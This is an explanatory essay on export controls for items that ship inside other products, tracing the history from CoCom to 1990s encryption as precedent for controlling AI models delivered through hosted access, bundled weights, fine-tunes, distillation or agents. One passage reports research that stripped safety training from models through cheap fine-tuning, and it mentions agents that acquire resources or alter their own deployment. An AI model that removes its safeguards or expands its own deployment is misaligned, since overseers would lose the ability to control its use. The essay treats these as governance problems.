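# Export controls on embedded components, and the control points left for frontier AI

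## What export controls cover and what it means for AI to ship as a component

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or other dangerous uses. The controls are simple to apply when an item such as a machine tool ships on its own, but harder when the controlled item ships inside another product, as a processor does inside a laboratory instrument. AI models often ship inside other products too, because the companies that train large models also supply them to integrators, which are firms that build other companies' components into their own products.

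Suppose a software firm in Lisbon sells a program that reads contracts and flags unusual clauses. An American developer trained the language model that does the reading. The program comes in two versions that look the same to the lawyer using them. The online version sends each contract to a model on the developer's servers and receives the answer. The offline version is for law offices that will not let documents leave the building. Its installer contains a model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. The Lisbon firm downloaded those weights from a public website where the developer had posted them.

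Now suppose the US government decides that one of the firm's customers, a law office outside Europe, should not have the use of such a model. For the online version, the government could go to the developer, an American company that runs the model and can close any account. The developer knows the Lisbon firm but may never have heard of the law office. The Lisbon firm could quickly cut off the law office, but it answers first to Portuguese and EU law. For the offline version, the developer's only involvement was putting the weights on a website. The Lisbon firm can refuse to sell more copies, but it cannot remove the model from computers that already have it unless it built in a way to do so. A customer with a little skill could also download the same weights from the website.

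Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded. Toh and Jain want the most capable models kept off public download sites, but their list does not depend on that view.

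### How an export licence works

Most of the law at issue is American. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department oversees commercial items that could serve as weapons or help to make them (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce does this through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

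According to BIS's *Part 732*, which takes exporters through the EAR step by step, an exporter's duties depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter identifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, including electronics, computers and sensors, each divided into five groups lettered A to E. An entry's number gives its category and group, so 6A007 is in category 6 (sensors) and group A (equipment). The entry also gives the reasons for control, which for 6A007 are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination on the Country Chart, where an X means that the export needs a licence. Exporters normally classify their own goods, though they can ask BIS to do it. An honest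 mistake in classification does not excuse a missing licence.

Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to export under certain conditions without applying for a licence. Otherwise the exporter files an application. If BIS intends to refuse it, BIS sends the applicant its reasons in writing, and the refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the applicant persuades BIS to change its decision. A licence comes with terms, and breaking them is itself a violation.

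The list-based controls described so far depend on an item's technical description and its destination. End-use and end-user controls depend instead on who the customer is and what the item will be used for. They also reach items that appear nowhere on the list, including the large residual class that BIS labels EAR99. Their general form is the catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when there is a known or suspected end use or end user of concern. Whether a licence is required therefore often depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR's glossary, BIS's *Part 772*, defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists, which officials may infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. An exporter who avoids asking can therefore still be found to have knowledge, but one who asks and is told a convincing lie does not have it.

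A list-based rule requires the American developer to measure its own model, which it can do in-house. An end-use rule requires someone to find out what the law office does with its contract reader, and the developer is two steps up the supply chain from that office.

### Goods, software, technology, and what counts as an export

BIS divides all items into commodities, software and technology. Software means programs fixed in some tangible medium. Technology means the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, and it can take the form of a blueprint, a formula, a manual or a conversation. Commodities are all other articles, materials and supplies. A lathe is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the information needed to build another lathe is technology.

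Model weights fit this scheme awkwardly. They are a computer file, which suggests software, but they do nothing until a program loads them, and they look more like a very long table of settings than a set of instructions. The glossary's entry for model weights refers to item 4E091 on the control list, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology (know-how) rather than software.

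The choice matters because the rules on transfer differ by type. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export first as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an electronic one. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. American items stay under the EAR wherever they are, and foreign-made products can come under it if they contain enough controlled American content, so a firm in Lisbon may need a US licence to sell to a customer in São Paulo. A change of end use or end user within one foreign country is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

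A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Release includes letting the person see the material, so a visiting engineer who reads a controlled design off a colleague's screen has received an export. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. An American company can therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program whose source code it could not let that employee read.

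Export controls also cover passwords and software licence keys. A person who hands over a password, knowing that it will release controlled technology without authorisation, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology. A licence key has the same classification as the software it unlocks, so if BIS places a new licence requirement on software a customer already has, the next renewal key needs a licence too. This gives the seller and the government some control over a product after the sale.

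All these definitions concern items that move or information that people learn. When someone queries a hosted model, text travels in both directions but the weights stay on the server. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts.

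Publication takes technology and software almost entirely outside the EAR. The exclusion covers unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, cites this exclusion as the reason most open-source software lies outside the rules. Commodities have no equivalent exclusion because physical goods cannot be published.

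BIS still controls some published material, including some encryption software and files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. A separate ban on Americans supporting weapons-proliferation projects also applies even when the material is published. There is some room for argument over whether the exclusion for published material covers AI models whose licences forbid certain uses. The exclusion concerns restrictions on passing the material on, so a limit on use alone probably does not defeat it, but a ban on redistribution might.

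Other governments keep their own control lists, and four multilateral regimes coordinate them: the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles and drones, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use items. According to Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues in *The export control regimes*, the regimes work by consensus and their commitments are politically but not legally binding. Enforcement therefore depends on national law and, in the European Union, on a common regulation.

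### Five forms in which AI capability ships

The EAR defines a component as something useful only in conjunction with a finished item, as an engine is with a car. A language model does not fit that definition because it is useful by itself in a chat window. AI fits better under the looser notion of an embedded component, meaning a part, program or model that is supplied as part of another product or called by it. This includes the model behind the online contract reader, which calls the model but does not contain it.

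The online version uses hosted access. The model stays on the supplier's servers, and the product reaches it through a programming interface, or API. The integrator receives an account and a secret key, and pays for what its customers use. The supplier may be the developer or a cloud company that runs the developer's model.

With bundled weights, the model ships with the product or downloads when the customer installs it. Integrators often quantize the weights first, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Once installed, the model can run without connecting to an outside server.

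A fine-tuned derivative starts from an existing model's weights and continues the training on new examples, such as several thousand Portuguese leases. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so the file that changes hands can be tiny. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that tests on a released model reveal little about its derivatives. Suppliers also offer fine-tuning of hosted models, which keeps the derivative on their servers. Zhan and colleagues removed protections this way too, but with a hosted model the provider can notice this and withdraw access.

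A distilled model is trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Its developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains the new model on them. The new model contains none of the stronger model's weights, and its developer never needs to possess them, so a model whose weights have never been released can still be the source. The distilled model is often smaller and cheaper to run than the original.

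An agent, or a tool built on a model, adds software that lets the model open files, browse the web, run code, send messages, and continue from one step to the next. The underlying model can be hosted, bundled, fine-tuned or distilled. Toh and Jain grade autonomy on a five-level scale, from systems that only respond to prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start other agents or alter their own deployment. They would restrict a highly autonomous system more tightly than its capability alone would warrant, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of a single misuse or malfunction. The same weights can therefore be part of both a harmless product and a dangerous one.

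One product can combine several of these forms. The Lisbon firm might take a small model that another company distilled from a third company's large one, fine-tune it on leases, and build it into an agent that drafts letters to the other side's lawyers. The company that trained the large model may not know the product exists.

### Four conditions for a working control point

BIS does not inspect every parcel. It relies on exporters to classify the item, check the customer and hold back the shipment, and a rule works only where someone is in a position to do those things. Such a place in a supply chain is a control point, and it needs four conditions:

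- An identifiable party holds the item.
- That party can see the transfer.
- That party can tell permitted use from forbidden use.
- That party can stop the transfer or reverse it.

An identifiable holder is one that a regulator can name in a letter and, if necessary, take to court. The American developer of a hosted model easily meets this definition, but several thousand anonymous people with copies of the same model file do not.

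Regulators can track exports partly because exporters file shipment data electronically with US customs when goods leave an American port, but copying a file onto a second laptop creates no such record. Even physical goods tend to become harder to track after the first sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls on advanced chips are based on the assumption that someone can verify the end user and end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted buyers from getting the same computing power by renting it or by combining weaker chips.

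Permitted and forbidden uses are easiest to tell apart when a technical threshold settles the question, and hardest for general-purpose items. A model that can read contracts for a law office can read stolen contracts just as well. Because the item looks the same in both cases, the supplier has to judge the customer or the individual request.

Any seller can stop a transfer by declining the order. Reversing one after delivery is rarer, but it is possible where the product depends on something the supplier continues to provide, such as a server account or a licence key that expires.

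A complete control point also has to meet all the conditions at once. In the online contract reader example, the developer can close the account but cannot see the law office. The Lisbon firm can, but it may be beyond the regulator's practical reach. Unless the two companies share what they know, neither is a complete control point for that customer.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), export controls work reasonably well when the object is material and traceable, and downloadable weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. The claim is about whether authorities can detect an item and whether they can stop it, and the history of earlier controls can test both. The same four conditions apply to each case below, starting with physical, countable parts inside other machines.

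## Controlled parts inside other products, 1976–2014

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on trade with the Soviet bloc and China through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. At its largest, its seventeen members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom rested on an informal agreement, had a secretariat in Paris and maintained common lists of weapons and strategic goods. Each member issued its own licences, but it had to submit sales of the more sensitive items to the others, any of which could veto them. Ruohonen and Kimppa explain in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) that under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, members decide on their own exports and have no formal way to stop one another's.

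CoCom's lists mostly described whole items, such as a computer above a certain speed or a machine tool above a certain precision. A Soviet buyer who could not order a listed item might still get it inside an unlisted product. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described Soviet acquisition of Western technology as a national programme approved at the highest levels of party and government, so the risk was real. Officials tried controlling the part wherever it went, judging only the finished product, and setting a threshold between the two.

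### The case for controlling know-how

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force from industry and government what export controls should protect. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired it. Subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Their findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report.

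The task force concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than products. A country that learns how to make jet engines, rather than just buying one, can make thousands and then improve the design. The subcommittees ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries, with turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures at the top. Sales of products without maintenance and operating data came near the bottom, a little above trade exhibits, and the task force marked that whole group for decontrol. It thought taking a product apart rarely revealed how to manufacture it. It also stressed that a government cannot take back know-how once someone has released it.

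"Keystone" equipment was an exception. It is the single unusual machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines. Selling it teaches the buyer little about design, but it may be all the buyer lacks. For other finished goods, the task force wanted officials to look at a product's "intrinsic utility", meaning what it could do in anyone's hands, and to give less weight to the buyer's stated purpose. For know-how and manufacturing equipment, it thought officials should not rely on promises about end use at all.

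Another argument for dropping most products from the controls was that it would free officials to examine the dangerous transactions. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, of which 20 to 25 were for Communist countries, and it appeared to give a routine product sale as much attention as a deal to build a factory.

The task force's industry members had some reason to like this conclusion, because their firms sold high-technology products abroad and would have benefited from fewer controls on products. The ranking was a pooled judgement, which the task force itself called arbitrary, although the four subcommittees reached similar answers separately. Congress took up the idea in 1979 and told the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies. The list grew to hundreds of pages and never worked well as a basis for licensing, partly because know-how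 is hard to describe precisely enough for a customs officer or an exporter to recognise it.

Model weights have features of both of Bucy's categories. They work as soon as someone loads them, like a finished product, but they also give the recipient a base for building further models, which is what the task force feared from know-how.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved keystone equipment with a crucial part from another country. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large nine-axis milling machines that could cut ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the cutting heads. CoCom barred the export of such machines, but the sellers told their governments they were exporting simpler equipment,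 and by 1983 the machines had gone to a shipyard in Leningrad.

No inspector caught the sale, but a former employee of a trading firm that had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom about it in late 1985. The affair became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the Capitol lawn. A 1988 law barred the two parent companies from US government contracts for three years and banned imports from the subsidiaries that had made the sale. Bucy's task force had proposed a different penalty in 1976, cutting off know-how to any CoCom country that let a controlled technology through.

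How much the machines helped the Soviet navy remains disputed. American officials said the machines let Soviet yards make quieter propellers, which made submarines harder to track. Critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines were running, and that Soviet spies had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines.

Both sellers in this case were identifiable, knew what they were shipping, and could have refused. The weak point was that the Japanese and Norwegian governments relied on forms filled in by the sellers to tell permitted machines from forbidden ones. Neither government was responsible for the complete machine with its controller.

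The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, which interprets the current American control list, requires an exporter to classify a machine tool and its control unit separately. If either needs a licence, the whole system does. A computer fitted with motion-control boards for machine tools can come under control even when neither the computer nor the boards would need a licence alone. These provisions do not extend to combinations in general, because officials wrote them for one type of equipment that they understood well.

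### Microprocessors in other equipment, 1984–1991

By the early 1980s, laboratory instruments, medical scanners and factory machines were being built with microprocessors, and a strict reading of the computer controls would have caught many of these products. CoCom agreed on new computer rules in July 1984. *Relaxed Rules for Computer Exports Spur Interest in Soviet-Bloc Markets* (Calonius and Karlin, 1984) describes several years of tough negotiation before the agreement. The American version of the rules took effect on 1 January 1985.

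The limits were based on how fast a computer processed data. According to Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, a computer sold by itself needed no license if it ran below two million bits a second and had a small memory. The limits were higher for built-in computers, which the rules divided into two kinds. An "embedded" computer was an integral part of the product and needed no license up to 28 million bits a second. An "incorporated" computer could be removed without impairing the product's function and needed no license up to five million. In both cases, the product itself also had to be free of licensing. A firm could therefore export a processor 14 times as fast as the limit for a separate computer, without a license, if the processor was an integral part of such a product.

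The scope of the decontrol depended on the definition of "embedded". Dan Hoydysh, a Commerce Department official, told Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, that the definition was vague and did not match how industry built things. One reading would leave the decontrol "an empty box". Manufacturers tended to put general-purpose boards into their instruments because that was cheaper than designing special ones, and general-purpose boards are easy to reprogram or reuse. Roger Grossel, a member of a Commerce advisory committee, told Lachica that some of the restrictions depended on whether a user could reprogram the computer or change its purpose with new software.

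Congress wrote a similar test into the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. The government could not control a product merely because it contained an embedded microprocessor, provided nobody could use or alter the processor for anything other than its function in that product. According to a memo on the Act in the Reagan Library, Commerce had already removed controls on many such products with the Pentagon's agreement, particularly scientific and medical equipment, and it was unclear how many more the provision would decontrol.

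The same Act strengthened a second reason to drop a control, known as foreign availability. If Communist countries could already get an item from another source in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, the Act provided a procedure for removing the American control and for seeking to remove CoCom's, because the control would then lose the exporter a sale without keeping the item from the buyer. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that controls were also leading foreign customers to see the United States as an unreliable supplier and turn elsewhere. The panel also cited estimates from the Pentagon, the department that most wanted strict controls, that without them the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and the United States would have to spend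 $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up.

Export limits on personal computers quickly became outdated. In July 1989 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines built around Intel's 80286 processor, about five years after IBM had put that chip in a desktop computer, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). A year later CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers up to those using the next-generation 80386, with up to 32 megabytes of memory, according to Tech Monitor. In 1991 CoCom halved its list of controlled civilian technologies, which it had already cut by a third the year before, and minicomputers and workstations became available to Soviet buyers, Tech Monitor reported. The end of the Cold War explains much of this, but the 80286 decision came before the Berlin Wall fell, when firms in several countries were already making copies of IBM's computer.

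### The principal-element rule

CoCom's control lists carried an anti-evasion rule that survives in many national lists today. Under the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021), as under the British and EU lists, uncontrolled goods need a licence if they contain one or more controlled components that are their principal element and could feasibly be removed or used for other purposes. A valuable component that breaks when removed does not trigger the rule, unless it has another use while still in place.

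Officials decide whether a component is the principal element by weighing its quantity, its value, the technological know-how in it, and any other special circumstances. For example, a firm would need a licence if it bolted twelve controlled pressure sensors, at $3,000 each, into a $4,000 steel cabinet and called the result a monitoring station, because the sensors make up $36,000 of the $40,000 product and are easy to remove with a spanner. The firm would not need a licence for one of those sensors in a $400,000 freeze-dryer for a food factory, because the single sensor is less than 1% of the value and nobody would buy the freeze-dryer to get it.

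The know-how test could change the second answer. If only two companies in the world could make that sensor, and a missile programme needed exactly one, an official could reasonably call it the principal element despite its price. The rule sets no figure for any of the tests and doesn't rank them, so two governments can disagree about the same freeze-dryer.

For computers, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary defines a principal element as a part whose replacement cost exceeds 35% of the whole system's value. The replacement cost is what the manufacturer or integrator paid for the part, and the system's value is its normal international selling price to an unrelated buyer. A $7,000 computer in a $20,000 instrument is exactly 35% of the value and so is not a principal element, but a $7,100 computer is. A computer that is not a principal element but is essential to the instrument's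 operation takes the instrument's control status. The know-how for building the computer keeps its own control status.

American practice is looser for most other machines. Under Part 770, the licence for an assembled machine generally covers the ordinary parts inside it, unless the exporter built them in to evade a licence. Under the same part, a bearing fitted into a machine "loses its identity as a bearing", but a spare bearing shipped in the same crate may need its own licence. Encryption is the main exception, because it usually keeps its own classification wherever a firm installs it.

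### The de minimis rule

The principal-element rule concerns goods leaving the country that controls the part. The de minimis rule applies later, when a foreign manufacturer has built American parts into its own product and wants to sell that product to a third country. The United States claims authority over the sale only if the controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value. Congress gave the idea a statutory basis in 1988, when it broadened the microprocessor clause into a general one. The government could not control a product solely because of its parts if they were essential to it, customarily sold with it, and worth 25% or less of its value, unless the product as a whole was militarily significant. The clause is section 5(m) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Legal Authority* (2007), a compilation of export statutes.

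The calculation in current regulations is simple:

share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count as controlled content. BIS counts an American part only if sending it to the product's destination, in the form the manufacturer received it, would require a licence. The same product can therefore contain more controlled content when it is shipped to one country than to another. Restrictions that apply to particular customers or end uses do not count. The part must also be essential to the product, customarily included in its sale and shipped with it. The manufacturer values the part at its fair market price where it makes the product, and the product at its fair market price where it sells it. A low price between affiliated companies does not count as a fair market price.

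There are three thresholds:

- 25% for most destinations.
- 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain the countries under the tightest US restrictions.
- Zero for certain items, so that any amount of the listed American content brings the product under US control.

The zero list includes some fast foreign-made computers with controlled American chips, foreign encryption technology that draws on controlled American encryption technology, some jet-engine technology, and military and satellite parts bound for certain countries. More recent entries cover chip-making equipment.

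American software that travels with a foreign machine and is configured for it counts as "bundled", even if it arrives on a separate disk. The exporter may include it in the calculation of American content only if it is unlisted or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. All other software needs its own assessment, and software re-exported separately stays under American control whatever its value. Until 2008 exporters had to calculate the American shares of hardware, software and technology separately, as Export Law Blog explained at the time, so an instrument with few American parts could still come under American control if the program that ran it was American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) made bundled software part of the hardware calculation.

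In a hypothetical example, a German firm sells a laboratory imaging system for $40,000. It contains a $6,500 sensor, a $2,500 processor board, a $1,200 power supply and $800 of bundled control software, all American.

- Suppose that, for the first customer's country, only the sensor and the board would need a licence. The controlled content is $9,000, which is 22.5% of the price. That is below 25%, so the sale is outside US jurisdiction.
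- Suppose that the next customer is in a Group E:1 country, where all four items would need a licence. The controlled content is $11,000, or 27.5%. That is well above 10%, so the firm needs American permission.
- Suppose that competition forces the German firm to cut its market price to $35,000 everywhere. For the first customer's country, $9,000 is now 25.7% of the price, and the same machine has come under US control.

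The German firm does this calculation itself and keeps a record of its method. It has to send BIS a one-time report only for technology, and if BIS doesn't respond within 30 days, the firm may rely on its own figures. The control point is therefore a foreign company that applies American law to its own costs and has a strong interest in a low result.

The rule also excludes anything that is not physically or digitally in the product, including technology and source code that the firm used to design or make it. A foreign product designed entirely from American know-how can therefore have an American share of zero. The foreign direct product rule, which became important for advanced chips, covers some of these products.

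### The see-through rule and the airliner gyroscope

Parts on the State Department's Munitions List have no de minimis threshold, so a part stays under the department's control however small or cheap it is and whatever product a company builds it into. The product then needs the department's approval to leave the United States or to pass from one foreign owner to another. Exporters call this the see-through rule.

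The QRS-11 was a small quartz sensor, or "gyrochip", that measured how fast an object was turning. A California company developed it, and the Maverick air-to-ground missile used it for guidance. It was cheap and reliable, so instrument makers put it into the backup displays that show airline pilots whether their aircraft is level. Between 2000 and 2003 Boeing delivered about ninety airliners with the chip to foreign customers, including some in China, without State Department licences. Press reports put the chip's price at less than $2,000, which is less than 0.004% of the value of a $50 million aircraft.

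The State Department accused Boeing of continuing to ship after it knew the chip was on the Munitions List, and in 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million. By then the government had already moved chips installed in a civil aircraft's standby instruments to Commerce's jurisdiction, while keeping tighter controls on the chip by itself.

All four conditions for a control point were present. Boeing was easy to identify, an airliner is hard to ship unnoticed, the Munitions List settled whether the part was controlled, and Boeing could have held back the aircraft. But the control probably achieved little, because a government that wanted gyroscopes for missiles was unlikely to buy passenger jets to get them. Under the principal-element rule, the chip's quantity and value would have been too small for it to count, and under Part 770 the aircraft's own licence status would have covered it. The see-through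 rule is the easiest of the three to apply because it requires no judgement or calculation, but for the same reason it treats a part in a Boeing 737 the same way as a part in a missile.

### Commercial satellites, 1999–2014

The same rule governed the commercial satellite industry for fifteen years. In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving export control of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to Commerce. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch, and engineers from the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, took part in a review of the failure. Congressional investigators later concluded that American companies had given China information that could improve its missiles as well as its launchers. Congress responded by returning satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from March 1999. Loral and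 Hughes, the other company involved, later settled charges for $20 million and $32 million respectively.

From then on, a European satellite with one listed American valve or amplifier needed American approval to go to its customer or launch site. China was effectively closed as a launch site because the State Department would not approve launches there. Foreign buyers of American satellites also needed licences for technical discussions before they could settle the design.

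American firms lost market share, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. By one much-quoted estimate, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before 1999 to 50% by about 2008. By another, their share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The second series starts four years before the law changed, so the law cannot account for all of that decline.

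European manufacturers began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, meaning satellites without parts controlled by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which implement the Munitions List. Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, replaced American parts with European ones, and Chinese rockets launched several of the resulting satellites, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. The law was meant to keep American technology from reaching China, but it also gave foreign suppliers of competing parts a protected market.

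Even the ITAR-free label was hard to guarantee. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over exports it had misclassified, and some of its parts had gone into satellites that Thales Alenia sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia had tried to exclude controlled parts but could not be sure what its satellites contained, and it gave up the line.

Industry groups blamed the law for most of the decline. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, companies, which wanted the law changed, attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. That was a large sum for small parts makers, who depended on foreign orders, but modest beside the revenue of an industry whose main customer was the US government. Other causes also contributed to the decline. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders everywhere, European manufacturers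 had merged into stronger competitors, and the market was so small, at around twenty large satellites a year, that a few contracts could shift market shares by many points. The evidence for the rule's effect is strongest lower in the supply chain, where European firms paid to design out American parts and would have had little reason to do so without the rule.

In 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites to Commerce's list, and most commercial ones returned there in 2014. The see-through principle partly survived. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015), the threshold for most of the transferred satellite parts became 25% for most countries and zero for those under American arms embargoes, including China. A European satellite containing some of these parts could now go to Brazil without American permission, but not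 to China if it contained even one.

### Illustration: a component's share of price and its share of capability

The figures here are invented. Suppose that the Lisbon firm charges a law office €10,000 a year for the online version of its contract reader. It pays the American developer €400 of that for the model and another American company €3,000 for a document database, so the database is 30% of the product's price and the model is 4%. If the database company withdrew, the firm could switch to one of a dozen competitors within a few weeks. If the developer withdrew and no comparable model were available, the product would only store files.

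Next year the developer halves its price and supplies a better model, so the model's share falls to 2% while the product becomes more capable. In the offline version, the firm downloaded the weights for free, so their share is zero even though they do the same job.

BIS would not run this calculation on the contract reader, because a hosted model does not travel with the product and published weights mostly fall outside the EAR. The calculation still shows a problem with using price as the measure. Price reflects competition and the cost of supplying one more copy, which for software is close to zero. A measure of capability would have to account for what the product could no longer do without the component and how long the buyer would need to replace it. Of the tests in these three rules, only the know-how factor in the principal-element rule comes close to this, and it is the one nobody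 has managed to quantify.

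## Encryption inside ordinary software, 1992–2021

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is the closest precedent for AI as an embedded component, because software companies came to build small pieces of it into nearly every program they sold. Browsers, email programs and operating systems all need some. Few customers choose a program for its encryption, and strong encryption costs about as much to supply as weak, so a rule based on a component's share of the product's price would miss it. But encryption can be the only part of a program that matters to an agency that intercepts foreign communications.

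Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why limits on exports also limited encryption inside the United States. (Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.) American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. They had to design security into a product from the start, and making a second, stronger edition for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak edition everywhere. The export rules thus had much of the effect of a law restricting domestic encryption, which the government never seriously tried to get through Congress.

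### Munitions status and the 40-bit limit

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments. The State Department licensed all of it as a munition, whatever its use. An exporter needed a separate licence for each product and each named customer, and approval could take weeks or months. These rules suited a maker of military radios better than a software company, which sold through resellers who often did not know the final buyers or would not name them. Under the law, it also made no difference whether a refused buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

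As civilian demand grew, officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. Diffie and Landau point out that this doesn't work well, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. But key length was at least easy to measure. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

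Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in a month or so. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. Forty bits was too weak to protect personnel records, but it was still a concern for the NSA. The agency's equipment had to pick out messages worth recording in a fraction of a second each, and even weak encryption on a few per cent of the world's traffic would have made that much harder.

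Companies responded with "international" editions. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the international edition in eight days, using about 120 workstations. In 1996 Lotus gave foreign customers of its Notes office software 64-bit keys, but the program attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form only the NSA could read, which left the agency 40 bits to search.

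A web server had to work with both editions of a browser, so the protocol that set up secure connections included a group of deliberately weak "export" options. Each connection began with the browser and the server choosing an option they both supported.

### Key recovery and the 56-bit window, 1993–1998

The government then offered stronger encryption on the condition that it could still read the messages. Its first attempt, the Clipper system of 1993, combined an 80-bit algorithm with built-in access for government agencies, but few people bought it.

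The second attempt used export licences as the incentive. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, renamed BIS in 2002), moved control of most commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce. A company could now export products with 56-bit keys if it promised to develop or sell "recoverable" ones, meaning products that let officials with legal authority read the user's data without the user's knowledge or help. The company had to submit a business and marketing plan with milestones. The permission lasted six months, and BXA renewed it only if the company kept to the plan. The arrangement was due to end at the end of 1998. Integrators and resellers could use the permission only if BXA had classified the original maker's product, and their permission expired on the same day as the maker's, so their exports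 under it depended on the maker keeping its promise.

The rule also removed several ordinary limits on the EAR for encryption. There was no de minimis threshold. Foreign availability no longer counted as a reason to lift the control, and President Clinton said that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information. Published encryption software also stayed under control. Posting it online counted as an export unless the site checked that each computer requesting it was in the United States, although a printed book containing the same code was exempt.

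The book exemption had already embarrassed the government somewhat. Phil Zimmermann had written an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it had spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface chosen so that a computer could scan it easily, and the government did not object.

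Key recovery attracted few customers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. That September the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. According to Diffie and Landau, users around the world had by then come to expect 128-bit keys.

### The 2000 liberalisation

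In December 1998 the administration persuaded the Wassenaar countries to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control stronger ones. But each country could apply the agreement as it saw fit, and European governments lost interest in helping after reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network that targeted commercial communications channels. In Washington, a House bill to loosen the controls cleared all five committees with jurisdiction in 1999. The administration agreed to loosen them before the full House could vote, and so kept the power to write the rules.

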